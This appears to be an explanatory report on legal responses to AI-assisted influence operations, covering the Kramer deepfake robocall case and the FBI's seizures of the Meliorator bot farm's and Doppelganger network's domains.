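Conspiracy to defraud the United States is the broadest option, since "defraud" here includes obstructing an agency's lawful work by deceit, even if the government loses no money. In 2018 prosecutors charged the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg troll farm, with this offence, alleging that it had hidden its activities from the agencies that oversee campaign spending, foreign agents and visas. The offence comes close to punishing covert influence itself, although the legal victim is the agency rather than the voter.

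Wire fraud requires an intended loss of money or property, so it fits an operator who cheats donors or a bank better than one who only misleads readers. Identity theft requires a real victim and an accompanying felony from a fixed list. That list includes wire fraud but not sanctions breaches or trademark offences, so prosecutors could not simply add identity theft to the sanctions and trademark theory in the Doppelganger case, even though the operators used real journalists' names.

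### Britain, Denmark and France

Britain does treat the deception as part of the crime. Under section 13 of the National Security Act 2023, a person commits foreign interference by engaging in prohibited conduct for a foreign power, or to benefit one, while intending or being reckless about a listed effect, such as interfering with how people take part in political processes. Prohibited conduct includes misrepresentation, which can concern a person's own identity or purpose and can involve true information. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

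A cloned news site run for the Kremlin closely fits the offence of foreign interference. Prosecutors do not need to show a sanctions listing, a payment or a copied trademark, but they must prove the link to a foreign power and the defendant's state of mind. The offence covers conduct abroad, but that alone does not bring an overseas operator before a UK court. It may have more effect through the Online Safety Act 2023, which makes foreign interference a priority offence and so requires platforms to reduce the risk of it on their services.

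Denmark's offence is narrower. Section 108 of its Criminal Code, amended in 2019, punishes people who help a foreign intelligence service to influence decision-making or public debate, with up to 12 years in prison if the operation concerns an election. It would cover helping a bot farm run by an FSB officer, but might not cover working for the SDA, because the SDA's client is the Presidential Administration, which is not an intelligence service.

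France focuses on stopping the material quickly. Under a 2018 law, in the three months before a national election, a judge can order platforms and hosts to stop the spread of false claims that could distort the vote. The judge must decide within 48 hours, and the claims must be spreading deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means. The Constitutional Council limited the power to claims that are manifestly false and manifestly likely to affect the vote. The procedure can be used against an anonymous operator because it does not require identifying a culprit. But the conditions are so strict that in 2019 a Paris court rejected the first application, which concerned a minister's tweet.

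### What difference AI makes

AI is not an element of any of the US offences above. The Justice Department's announcements describe the operators' AI tools at length, but a bot farm whose staff wrote every biography by hand would have broken the same laws. Operators could even use AI to avoid an identity theft charge, by generating a face and inventing a name for a fake account instead of stealing a real American's photograph and name.

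Some newer laws make AI part of the offence. Since 2024, article 226-8 of the French Criminal Code has made it an offence to publish AI-generated content that reproduces a person's image or words without their consent, unless the fabrication is obvious or labelled. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the material appears online. A clip like the one of Šimečka and Tódová would probably qualify, but investigators would still have to identify its maker.

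The US federal deepfake offence, created in 2025, covers intimate images. Many states have passed their own laws on deepfakes of political candidates, but these face the same free-speech objection as any other ban on political lies. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down California's ban on deceptive election deepfakes for that reason.

Since August 2026, article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The duty extends to users outside the EU if their output is used inside it, so it formally binds a contractor in Moscow, but the penalty is a regulator's fine, which such a contractor can ignore.

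No government is publicly known to have used a deepfake offence or an AI labelling duty against a state-linked operator. These laws are more useful against people whom a court or regulator can reach, although the best-known American deepfake case suggests that even then a conviction is far from certain.

### The prosecution of Steven Kramer

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's told them to "save your vote for the November election". Steven Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, admitted arranging the calls. He had no known link to a foreign state. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, but the Phillips campaign denied any involvement.

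Investigators could reconstruct almost everything about the calls. According to the Federal Communications Commission's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer wrote the script himself and sent it to a street magician he knew, who made the recording with ElevenLabs software. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. Kramer deliberately chose a caller ID number linked to a former state Democratic chair who was leading a write-in campaign for Biden. By 7:12 that evening, his contractor had placed 9,581 calls.

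State prosecutors charged Steven Kramer under two statutes, quoted in the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024). Felony voter suppression means knowingly trying to deter someone from voting by deceptive or misleading means. The misdemeanour applies to a caller who "falsely represents himself or herself as a candidate for office". Prosecutors mentioned the artificial voice as one form of the deception, but a human impressionist could have committed both offences. The original indictments contained 13 counts of each. He was tried on 11 of each, in a single case combining charges from several counties, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

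Kramer testified that he had meant to warn the public about AI. He also argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary, which the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned, was a meaningless straw poll. On the impersonation counts, his lawyers said that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary. Biden had stayed off the ballot but won through write-in votes. In June 2025 the jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts. Ramer (2025) writes in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that jurors "apparently agreed" with the defence, but juries do not give reasons, and some jurors may have believed his account of his motives.

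The FCC had already fined him $6 million, also without deciding whether the message was a lie. It relied on the Truth in Caller ID Act (47 U.S.C. 227(e)), which prohibits sending misleading caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm. Cooley's *FCC Proposes Big Fines for Robocall Violations* (2024) confirms that the proposed fine did not depend on the AI voice. The FCC treated voice cloning only as possible further evidence of a caller's intent.

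Three voters and the League of Women Voters then won a civil case against Kramer. A magistrate judge explained in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) that his acquittal did not bar the civil claims, because they rested on different statutes and a lower standard of proof. The judge found him liable under the Voting Rights Act, the federal robocall law and two state election laws. But Kramer never responded to the suit, so the court took the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true without testing them at trial. In November 2025 the court ordered him to pay each voter $7,500 and banned him from repeating the conduct anywhere in the country.

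Kramer says he will pay neither the voters nor the FCC, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The voters have a binding judgment they can enforce, but the FCC does not. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that FCC fines are not binding until the Justice Department wins a new jury trial, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains. The department has until September 2029 to sue Kramer, and it would have to persuade a second jury about the same calls. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls and needs to stay on good terms with the FCC, agreed to pay $1 million in August 2024.

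## Searching accounts and seizing domains: the Meliorator bot farm

Unlike Steven Kramer, who was within reach of American courts, the people who built and ran the Meliorator bot farm seem to have worked from Russia. But the FBI could serve court orders on the Arizona company that sold them two domain names and on the American social network where they opened their accounts.

### From RT to the FSB

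The project began inside RT. By early 2022 the broadcaster's leaders wanted ways to reach people other than television, and an employee whom the FBI calls Individual A proposed software that could run fake social media accounts in bulk. The proposal was timely for RT, whose American channel closed that March after two big distributors dropped it, according to CyberScoop's *US, international authorities seize Russian AI bot farm*. RT's leaders approved the idea. Individual B and others developed the software, and in April they began buying infrastructure, hiding their names and the fact that they were in Russia.

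In early 2023, with the Kremlin's approval and money, an FSB officer created what the FBI calls a private intelligence organisation. Its members included Individual A and other RT employees, and the officer and these employees had access to the bot farm. The US Department of Justice says the organisation's real purpose was to advance the work of the FSB and the Russian government. According to Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They’ve Unraveled A Russian Bot Network*, which summarises the search affidavit, the group also provided "investigative services" to RT as a cover, and the FSB hid its role from the broadcaster.

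An unnamed US government agency gave the FBI a tip about the two RT employees and the FSB officer, and FBI agents then looked for records that would confirm it. X gave them the email addresses behind some suspect accounts, and many of those addresses ended in unfamiliar domains. The registrar's records listed the buyer of one domain, mlrtr.com, as Milan Blokhin of Lithuania. The buyer had connected through a Lithuanian VPN, which masks a user's location.

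Google's records, unlike the registrar's, showed that someone in Russia had created the Google account linked to the domains. That account's recovery address was a second account, whose recovery address was a third. The third account dated from December 2015, years before the project, and its phone number belonged to one of the two RT employees. VOA's *Russia falsely denies ties with AI-operated disinformation bot farm on X* adds that the supposed Lithuanian had checked email from Moscow without the VPN.

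These records connect the domains fairly firmly to an RT employee, but not to the FSB or the Kremlin. According to Talking Points Memo, the unnamed agency supplied the link to them, and the public cannot see what it was based on. The sanctions theory depends on the FSB's involvement. The agency's information could help justify a warrant, but at a trial prosecutors would have had to prove it, probably with evidence the agency would rather keep secret.

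The state news agency RIA Novosti dismissed the American announcement as another accusation without evidence, though the evidence about the domains is detailed. RT's press service neither confirmed nor denied the story, and joked that millions of Russians enjoy working on the farm.

### Souls and thoughts

*State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024) is the fullest public description of the software. The FBI and the Cyber National Mission Force, a US military unit, wrote this advisory with Canada's cyber security centre, two Dutch intelligence services and the Dutch police so that social media companies could recognise the accounts.

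Operators connected to Meliorator remotely and worked in a control panel called Brigadir, Russian for "foreman". One tab held the "souls", the invented personas, and another held the "thoughts", the actions those personas would take. A second program, Taras, ran in the background. It contained the files that built the personas and carried out their actions, and it kept the finished personas in a database.

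To make a persona, or "soul", an operator picked an archetype and filled in as many details as they liked. The software supplied the rest, including a location, a political outlook and a life story, and registered the persona on X. Under "thoughts", the operator could tell one soul or a whole group to like, share, repost or comment on other people's posts, with a video or link attached, and could schedule these actions for later. The FBI and its partners found three kinds of account.

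| Account | Profile | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Full persona | Photograph, cover image, name, location and a short biography with political leanings | Spreading material, with the heaviest activity of the three |
| Bare account | A username and little or nothing else | Liking what others had already shared |
| Persona built from collected data | Details gathered by a web crawler associated with a site called Nemezida, or taken from other data collections | Repeating and amplifying posts by bots and real people, while looking the most genuine |

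The operators used the accounts to address people in the United States, Poland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, Ukraine and Israel, or to spread stories about those countries. The Justice Department's published examples date from October and November 2023, and most are clips of Vladimir Putin. "Ricardo Abbott", supposedly from Minneapolis, posted a clip in which Putin called parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania gifts from the Russian forces that had freed them from the Nazis. "Sue Williamson", supposedly from Gresham, posted a video claiming that fewer foreigners were fighting for Ukraine than public estimates suggested. A third persona posed as a constituent and answered a congressional or presidential candidate's posts about the war with a video of Putin justifying it.

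None of this looks like very sophisticated persuasion. The Abbott account had 23 followers, according to Talking Points Memo, and Putin's views on the Polish border probably interested few people in Minnesota. The FBI gave no audience figures for the other accounts, so 23 may not be typical.

### How much of it was AI

Christopher Wray, then FBI director, called this the first disruption of a Russian-sponsored bot farm enhanced with generative AI. The published technical evidence of AI use is more limited than his description suggests.

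The FBI and its partners say that AI technology produced the profile photographs, but in the next sentence they name the tool as Faker and say that it also supplied biographies and other details. Faker is an open-source library that programmers use to fill test databases with invented names and addresses. It mostly combines entries from lists and does not need a trained model. Meliorator's developers may have connected Faker to an image generator, or the agencies may have used the term "AI" loosely.

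It is less clear whether AI wrote any posts. The Justice Department says a bot farm may include text generation, but does not say that this one did. The FBI and its partners say Meliorator could formulate messages, choosing a topic and framing to suit the persona, but they name no language model, and templates could do this crudely. The published examples do not support VOA's unqualified statement that AI generated the propaganda, since a clip of a real speech needs no AI.

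The remaining functions are conventional automation that was routine for bot farms before generative AI: scheduling posts, making a group of accounts like the same message, storing identities in a database and logging in to old profiles. The third kind of account used no AI, according to the agencies, and was also the most convincing. AI probably supplied faces and possibly some of the text, while ordinary code let a small team run almost a thousand accounts.

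### What a search warrant does to an account

Agents search an online account by sending a warrant to the company that holds the data. Under the main statute, 18 U.S.C. 2703, investigators can get basic subscriber details, such as the name a customer gave at sign-up, with a subpoena that no judge has to approve, but they generally need a warrant to read private messages. To get one, an agent swears an affidavit that lists the accounts, describes the suspected crime and explains why the data should contain evidence of it. If a judge approves the warrant, the company gives the agents a copy of the data, and they search it for the material the warrant covers.

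The wording of these warrants can mislead, because "seizing" data means keeping a copy as evidence, and the user can still post. In the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Warrant by Telephone Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2703*, from an unrelated case, the judge found probable cause "to produce and search" the account data and also to "seize" data.

That may be why press reports of the Meliorator case differ. CyberScoop reported that the Justice Department had seized hundreds of accounts, and Defense One's *US, allies take down Kremlin-backed AI bot farm* (2024) reported that it had seized some of them. The department announced only a search of the accounts and has not published what it found.

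X had suspended what the department calls a significant number of the accounts before the FBI acted, and it then voluntarily suspended the rest. Neither X nor the department has said how many accounts were in each group. If X suspended most of the 968 in the first round, fewer than half of the suspensions could have resulted from the government's action.

### What a seizure does to a domain

Computers find one another by numerical IP addresses, and the Domain Name System translates names such as mlrtr.com into those numbers. Registrars, such as Namecheap, sell domain names to the public, and a registry keeps the master list of all names with a particular ending. The registry for .com is the American company Verisign. Each domain's entry in the list points to a name server, which other computers query to find the domain's website and mail server. Whoever can change that entry controls the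 domain, so the government can seize it without the owner's password or machine.

To get that control, agents need a seizure warrant, often from a magistrate judge. They serve it on the registrar or the registry, which replaces the owner's name servers with ones the FBI controls.

In another case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) authorised agents in March 2025 to seize four Namecheap domains, including newyorker.cloud, within 14 days. The order published with the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Seizure Warrant* (2026), which concerns two other sites, requires the company to give reasonable assistance and forbids it to frustrate the order unreasonably. The agent filed that affidavit under seal. Secrecy matters because an owner who heard about the application could move the site or the mail to another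 domain before the seizure.

A federal court in Arizona, where Namecheap has its headquarters, issued the warrants on 27 June 2024, ordering the company to redirect both domains to FBI servers. The Justice Department unsealed the affidavits on 9 July, and visitors to either domain then saw a notice from American, Canadian and Dutch authorities.

The effect on email is less visible but was more important here. When someone sends a message to an address at mlrtr.com, their mail system looks up where to deliver it using the domain's name server. Once the FBI controls the result of that lookup, new messages stop reaching the operators, even if their mail server is still running. Messages that arrived before the seizure stay where they are.

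A seizure is also legally provisional. To keep a domain permanently, the government normally has to bring a forfeiture case, which the owner can contest. To do so here, whoever used the name "Milan Blokhin" would have had to come forward under a real identity.

### Why mlrtr.com and otanmail.com were the weak point

X requires contact information to open an account, and the operators used email addresses. Anyone who controls a domain can create as many addresses on it as they like, so two domains were enough for the whole network. VOA, citing the FBI, reports that the operators registered 922 accounts with mlrtr.com addresses and 46 with otanmail.com addresses, which means about 95% of the accounts depended on mlrtr.com.

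The accounts still needed their email addresses after registration, because X sent verification codes to them. According to CyberScoop, the FBI agent who applied for the warrants predicted in the affidavit that losing the domains "would have a significant impact on the actor's malicious activities". The operators would no longer receive the codes that X used to screen out bots, and could not open new accounts with those addresses.

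The developers had also hosted the software at a subdomain of mlrtr.com, which is "Meliorator" without the vowels. The seizure therefore took away the address they used to reach their control panel, though they could presumably still connect by IP address or give the server another domain name.

The technical tables that the FBI and its partners published suggest why agents targeted the domains and not just the servers. Between April 2022 and July 2024, mlrtr.com pointed to four different IP addresses. The operators could change servers without losing the domain or the accounts registered with it. The second domain was not much of a backup, because it first appears in the tables in June 2023 and pointed to the same servers as mlrtr.com for much of the following year.

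The shared domains also helped investigators link fake Americans who had different names, faces and opinions, because an email address at mlrtr.com connected each of them to the same buyer. That buyer had used an American registrar, so prosecutors could cite the registrar's service in their sanctions theory, and the registrar had to obey the warrant.

### What the operators kept

The warrants did not cover the software, its server, the people who used it or the Kremlin money behind it. The advisory's tables list one IP address that mlrtr.com was still using at publication. The Justice Department announced no arrests and no seizure of funds.

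The operators could have replaced what they lost with little money or effort. A .com domain typically costs about $10 to $20 a year, and the software could build new personas automatically. An account with years of history and a real following would be harder to replace, but few of these accounts probably had one, judging by the 23 followers of "Ricardo Abbott". Five months before the seizure, RT's editor-in-chief, Margarita Simonyan, described a similar cycle of takedowns and replacements on Russian television. VOA quotes her saying that RT created many outlets with no visible connection to it, and that when 600 channels went down at once, "we have already made new ones". She was boasting, and she was talking about media channels in general rather than Meliorator, but the economics are similar.

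Publishing the technical details may have done more damage to the bot farm than seizing its domains. In their advisory, the agencies released parts of the code, the server addresses and a description of how the accounts behaved. They also advised platforms to verify that a human runs each account and to strengthen authentication checks. Platforms can use this information against accounts on any domain. It may have mattered most outside X, because the code already referred to Facebook and Instagram, although the software worked only on X as of June 2024. But the developers could also read the advisory and learn which parts of their system to rewrite.

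The affidavits did not name Individual A, Individual B or the FSB officer, and no US agency is known to have publicly identified them since. Individual A's reported job titles do not establish who the person is. The Justice Department describes Individual A as a deputy editor-in-chief of RT, while Talking Points Memo describes the person as running its "Directorate of Digital Journalism". Defense One pointed to a name on RT's website, but RT has had at least three deputy editors-in-chief, including two whom the US Treasury later sanctioned.

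The U.S. Department of the Treasury announced those sanctions on 4 September 2024 in *Treasury Takes Action as Part of a U.S. Government Response*. The people listed include an RT deputy editor-in-chief who, the Treasury says, acts for the FSB, and the head of a hacker group who was an FSB officer when he took charge of it. The Treasury does not mention Meliorator, though some of these details resemble the affidavits' descriptions of the people involved. It gives the most detail about a different RT operation, which recruited American influencers through a front company.

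Nine days later, the U.S. State Department's *Alerting the World to RT's Global Covert Activities* (2024) described a unit with cyber capabilities and links to Russian intelligence that the Russian government had placed inside RT in spring 2023. The unit resembles the FSB officer's private organisation in timing, cover and purpose, but the State Department does not say they are the same. If they are, the FSB cannot have hidden its role from everyone at RT, because the State Department says Simonyan knew about the unit directly.

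No charges over Meliorator are publicly known. The Justice Department said in July 2024 that its investigation was continuing, and prosecutors can keep an indictment sealed for years in the hope of arresting a defendant who travels abroad. Because the individuals are unnamed, outsiders also cannot tell whether any of them has since faced charges or sanctions over something else.

There is also no known public report of Meliorator being used again by late 2026. RT and the FSB may have abandoned it, which would be sensible after the FBI published parts of the code. But the lack of reports is weak evidence of that, because the name came from the developers' own files and domain and did not appear on the fake profiles. If the same team put a revised version on a new domain, researchers might find the accounts without recognising the software.

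## Seizing cloned news sites: the Doppelganger network

Like the Meliorator operators, the Doppelganger operators invented people, but they also invented newspapers or copied real ones. The public record on Doppelganger is much fuller because of the SDA's internal files, which the FBI had by the end of May 2024. In September, prosecutors published a dozen of these files, in Russian and in translation, with the Justice Department's affidavit for the seizure of 32 domains.

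### Who approved the work

Ilya Gambashidze, the SDA's founder, took notes at 20 or more meetings in the Russian Presidential Administration between April 2022 and April 2023. In the notes, a person with the initials SVK gives the instructions. The FBI agent identifies him as Sergei Vladilenovich Kiriyenko, President Putin's first deputy chief of staff, which fits the initials, the setting and his authority over the others.

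On 16 April 2022, seven weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Kiriyenko told the group to create a "nuclear psychosis" in Europe and to exaggerate. Gambashidze wrote down Kiriyenko's verdict on each proposed theme, such as "well received" or "need to work". By August the team was sending articles to Kiriyenko's office. Sofia Zakharova, a Kremlin information technology official, attended at least 13 of the meetings, and the FBI believes she carried reports to Kiriyenko and decisions back. According to a January 2023 note, the participants had "reported to the President about the project".

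In July 2022 Kiriyenko called the project "an impossible task" and, as the FBI reads the note, rejected a plan for five countries that others had talked him into. The group settled on Germany. However, The Insider (2026), a Russian investigative outlet with its own set of hacked SDA correspondence, reports that the Kremlin decided that summer to launch in five European countries. Kiriyenko may have changed his mind again, since the SDA later planned for France as well.

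Three organisations carried out the Doppelganger campaign. The SDA, a public relations firm, chose the themes and wrote much of the material. Structura, a technology firm that Gambashidze also founded, has offices in the building next door to the SDA's, and the security firm DomainTools concludes that it supplied the technical infrastructure. ANO Dialog, a non-profit set up by the Russian government and led by Vladimir Tabak, created the invented news outlets. The organisations shared material. On one day, for example, the same article about Bucha, the Ukrainian town where Russian troops killed civilians, appeared in English on a fake Guardian site, in Italian on a fake ANSA site and in German on a fake Spiegel site. Recent Reliable News (RRN), ANO Dialog's main outlet, carried it in six languages.

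### How readers reached the pages

The menu links on a cloned page led to the real newspaper's site. Only the full link to a particular article worked, so anyone who typed washingtonpost.pm into a browser saw a blank page or an error message. Search engines generally did not list the clones either. This made them hard for a moderator or a suspicious journalist to find without a link.

The fake profiles posted these links in comments. The Facebook pages that ran the advertisements had names such as "CNN California" and "California BBC". Many links led first to a throwaway address that redirected the reader to the clone. A platform that had blocked the clone's address might miss such a link, and the operators could later redirect the link to another site.

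In one document, the SDA's planners advise against pasting links to their own sites into comments in bulk, because the platforms would treat them as spam, delete them and expose the sites. They recommend linking instead to real influencers and real articles that support the same message. Some of the fake commenters may therefore never have linked to a clone.

The invented outlets worked more like ordinary websites. *Doppelganger* (2024), by the Atlantic Council's digital research lab, DFRLab, describes sites aimed at LGBTQ+ people, agricultural workers in Texas and Jewish Americans. An invented outlet could also approach people for interviews, which a fake Washington Post could hardly do without being found out. *Revealed* (Cristo, 2026) reports that a recent hack of RRN exposed a catalogue of more than 500 interviewees from over 50 countries, including European and American officials and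 retired NATO officers. Some apparently did not understand whom they were helping.

The SDA also kept a list of more than 2,800 influencers in 81 countries, whose posts it monitored to follow public opinion, and a similar list of more than 1,900 "anti-influencers" whose views it disliked. *Doppelgänger Debunking*, a post on the American national security blog emptywheel, corrects commentators who took the first list for a list of recruits. Gambashidze's notes show that the team wanted to recruit influencers, but being on the list is not evidence that someone agreed.

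### What AI did

The best evidence comes from OpenAI's records. According to the Justice Department's affidavit, people linked to Doppelganger registered for OpenAI services with five email addresses and used the accounts to generate and edit articles and comments for RRN and other sites. Browser cookies showed that someone had opened one of these email accounts on the same device as RRN's Gmail account. Cookies also linked another of the five addresses to 37 more, nearly all named after invented outlets.

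The evidence that AI was used in advertisements is a little weaker. Meta gave the FBI records of advertisements attacking American politicians, and the agent calls the use of AI to make the images and videos in them "apparent".

Researchers have since found other uses of AI. The security firm Recorded Future (2024) attributes a parallel operation, Undercut, to the SDA. Undercut's videos have AI-generated voiceovers. *Putin’s “Doppelgängers”* (Lyndell, 2026), The Insider's main investigation of the hacked correspondence, reports that the team's designers made deepfakes and that its strategists used AI to identify each country's most sensitive issues.

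Much of the operation needed no AI. The operators could clone a newspaper's page by copying its source code. The FBI also found at least 27 invoices to the SDA for translation. Six file names on an invoice from December 2023 match articles on the fake Washington Post or Fox News sites, so the SDA bought at least some of the text on the cloned sites from translators, who may have used AI themselves. The known OpenAI accounts seem to have served mainly the invented outlets.

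### What the planners proposed and what they carried out

The published files include three plans aimed directly at Americans. The Justice Department redacted the names of parties and candidates, but according to The Record's *DOJ seizes dozens of domains used in Russian influence campaigns*, the wording makes clear that the planners wanted Republican views on Ukraine to prevail. Some details of the "Good Old U.S.A." plan below come from emptywheel's *The Doppelgänger Dossier*, which goes through the exhibits one by one.

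| Plan | Audience and goal | Proposed methods | Public evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Good Old U.S.A. Project | Voters in six swing states, Hispanic and Jewish Americans, and gamers; raise opposition to supporting Ukraine from 41% to 51% | Social media groups, targeted advertisements, influencers, mass comments and memes | Advertisements about US politicians ran on Facebook, but nothing public ties them to this plan |
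| Guerrilla Media Campaign | Exploit political polarisation through eight topics | 8 to 10 posts and 40 to 60 comments, from accounts the planners expected to lose; videos in the style of Fox News | Fake Americans did post comments, but nobody has confirmed these quantities |
| U.S. Social Media Influencers Network | Over a million followers within a year | 200 Twitter accounts, four in each state, run as invented local activists | None |

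The influencers network did not involve any influencers, despite its name. The Record reports that the scheme used VPNs and servers in the United States, but the passage the affidavit quotes is a proposal, written in the future tense. The plan may have gone ahead without leaving public evidence, or the Kremlin may never have approved it.

Some of the work aimed at Americans began before these plans. In February 2023 someone leased electionwatch.live and 50statesoflie.com for two of the invented outlets. The SDA did not start developing the Good Old U.S.A. Project until that autumn, so the project cannot have been the origin of those sites and looks more like a contractor's pitch to expand existing work.

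For its Israeli campaign, the SDA proposed an outlet in Hebrew, Russian and English, possibly called "Normal Israel", with four articles, 20 posts and 300 comments a day. It hoped to influence Jewish voters in the United States as well as Israelis. An English-language site called Holyland Herald appeared, although no public document ties it to that proposal. Lyndell and Aronov (2026), in *Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman*, found that the operators had run fake websites, placed material in legitimate Israeli media and created bogus "expert centres". The proposal does not mention such centres, so in this respect the operators went beyond their plan.

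Other leaks confirm that the SDA did more than write proposals. In 2024 journalists obtained another set of its files. According to VSquare, a Central European investigative outlet, they include reports on thousands of fake comments and instructions for writing them, such as one to write as a 38-year-old German woman. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) estimates that the SDA spent at least $338,000 on advertisements in the EU after the EU sanctioned it. The estimate is based on 480 leaked screenshots from Facebook's advertising system and on advertisements that researchers had already found. These records are better evidence than the plans because they concern advertisements that ran.

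The SDA's own reports of success deserve more suspicion because it wrote them for a paying client. One exhibit collects 15 Western articles and reports about Doppelganger as proof that governments were "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project". Lyndell describes a similar folder of clippings prepared for the Presidential Administration. It includes a false story that President Zelensky's circle had bought yachts, which several American politicians repeated, and reports on Stars of David that vandals painted on buildings in Paris. Lyndell attributes both to the network. But the yacht story also appeared on a site founded by John Mark Dougan, a former US Marine living in Russia, and the folder alone shows only that the SDA wanted credit. Lyndell concludes that the team had more failures than successes.

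The October 2026 investigation mainly adds detail about the staff and organisation. Lyndell describes a team of hundreds that includes Foreign Ministry staff and graduates of MGIMO, the Moscow university that trains diplomats. According to The Insider, the SDA divided its work into a "European counter-campaign" and, from early 2023, a "Ukrainian counter-campaign" under another Kremlin official, Alexander Kharichev. SDA employees forged orders from Ukraine's Defence Ministry for the Ukrainian campaign and called such fabrications "augmented reality".

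### The 32 domains

Of the 32 domains on the warrant, 19 belonged to invented outlets and 13 imitated real ones. Nine of the clones copied foreign publications, including Bild, Der Spiegel and Le Monde. The other four copied American outlets: The Washington Post, the Jewish newspaper Forward and Fox News (two domains).

By then most of the older clones were already offline. The FBI traced about 90 addresses to four false identities, which it calls Kamcopec, Kethorn, Kaspartill and Anguillet, but only 11 of those addresses were still active. The operators had let many of the others expire, and registrars or registries had taken some down. Around 10 July 2024, unknown people took over RRN's original address, rrn.world, renamed the site "Rotten Reliable News" and published information about Doppelganger's methods. The FBI agent says much of that information was accurate. The warrant covered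 RRN's replacement address, rrn.media, which the operators had leased for $42.90.

As in the Meliorator case, the order told registrars or registries to send visitors to FBI servers.

| Company | Location given in the warrant papers | Domains | Of which clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity Digital (registry) | Washington state | 11 | 5 |
| Namecheap (registrar) | Arizona | 6 | 0 |
| Verisign (registry) | Virginia | 6 | 1 |
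| GoDaddy (registrar and registry) | Arizona | 3 | 3 |
| NameSilo (registrar) | Arizona | 2 | 0 |
| Tucows (registrar) | Washington state | 2 | 2 |
| Sarek Oy (registrar) | Finland | 1 | 1 |
| Micronesia Investment and Development Corporation (registry) | Palau | 1 | 1 |

ANO Dialog was not yet under US sanctions when the agent swore the affidavit, so the sanctions theory for its outlets depended largely on Kiriyenko, who was already sanctioned. Prosecutors added the trademark offence only for the four clones of American publications. The Washington Post's owner had registered the paper's name, logo and slogan, "Democracy Dies in Darkness", with the US Patent and Trademark Office, but the affidavit cites no American registrations for the foreign newspapers.

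The trademark theory was useful because the sanctions theory fits the four clones of American news sites badly. All four domains have foreign registries, in France, India, China and Palau. The operators had leased washingtonpost.pm and forward.pw through Sarek Oy, a Finnish registrar, so neither lease obviously involved an American supplier or a payment into the United States. The trademark offence requires neither, and it was enough that FBI agents could open the counterfeit pages in Pennsylvania.

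If the law allows a domain to be seized, a US judge can compel either its registry or its registrar to redirect it, provided the company being compelled is American. If both are abroad, the government needs a company's voluntary cooperation or help from the foreign state. The affidavit cites a law that lets prosecutors send a warrant abroad under a treaty. The US Department of Justice announced an "ongoing seizure" of all 32 domains but did not say whether the companies in Finland and Palau had agreed to help.

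Two other clones were still active and, in the FBI's view, under the SDA's control, but they are not on the list. The operators had moved dailymail.top from Namecheap to Alibaba Cloud in October 2023. The registry for .top is also Chinese, so the address no longer depended on any American registrar or registry. The operators had moved delfi.top, which imitated a Baltic news site, to Tucows, the same company that the FBI asked to redirect fox-news.top, another .top address. The affidavit does not explain why delfi.top was left off the list. The most likely reason is that Fox News had registered American trademarks and prosecutors had no equivalent for Delfi.

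Operators can learn from the seizures to buy addresses such as bild.com.co or bild.top through registrars outside the United States. These addresses cost about as much as ones bought through a registrar in Arizona and are harder for an American court to seize.

### From registration to click: bild.work

One of the seized clones, bild.work, imitated the German tabloid Bild. The user behind the Kamcopec identity opened a GoDaddy account as "Iakov Shultz", with a Polish address and phone number, and used it to lease more than 30 domains. The user connected through rented servers outside the United States. The leases that the FBI examined were made between 4:22 a.m. and 6:08 p.m. Moscow time, too wide a range to prove much about the buyer's location.

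The buyer paid for bild.work with a credit card that an American bank had issued to an American company with staff in Russia. This is a weak point in the laundering theory, which requires that the money came from abroad. The FBI agent infers that the buyer either sent the company money from Russia or paid off the card from there. The evidence of foreign money is stronger for clones bought with cryptocurrency under other identities. Agents traced those payments to an exchange account whose owner had supplied Russian identity documents and logged in only from Russia.

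In February 2024 the domain's registration moved from GoDaddy to GMO Internet, a Japanese registrar. GoDaddy could no longer redirect the domain as its registrar, but a GoDaddy subsidiary runs the registry for .work, so the FBI sent the order there. Prosecutors also argued that part of GMO's fee would have gone to that American registry.

According to the affidavit, readers reach all the clones in a similar way. A reader clicks a link in a comment or advertisement. The browser looks up bild.work, and the registry's entry directs it, through a name server, to the machine that holds the fake article, which looks like a page from Bild. The court order requires the registry to change that entry, after which the same link brings up an FBI notice.

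Seizing a clone's domain does not affect the advertisement, the server that holds the article or the profile that posted the link. If the link goes through a forwarding address, the operators can point that address at a new clone, and every old post will work again. To stop that, the government would have to seize the forwarding address too, or the platform would have to remove the posts.

It is also unclear who held some of these domains at the time of the seizure. The FBI says the Kamcopec user moved bild.work and four others to new registrars. But lemonde.ltd and leparisien.ltd went to Nameshield, a French company that manages domain names for businesses, so Le Monde and Le Parisien may already have recovered them. The agent acknowledges Süddeutsche Zeitung seems to have taken over one of the Kamcopec domains.

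### Named in court papers, but not charged

The affidavit names Kiriyenko, Gambashidze, Zakharova, Tabak and Nikolai Tupikin, the head of Structura, and describes what each of them did, but a seizure warrant does not charge anyone with a crime. Prosecutors indicted two RT employees the same day, but over a different operation.

As of early December 2026, no charges against any of the five over Doppelganger are publicly known. The Insider's November 2026 account of the network reports new EU sanctions on SDA employees but mentions no prosecution. As with Meliorator, there could be a sealed indictment, although the managers are probably careful about where they travel, having known since September 2024 that American investigators have their files.

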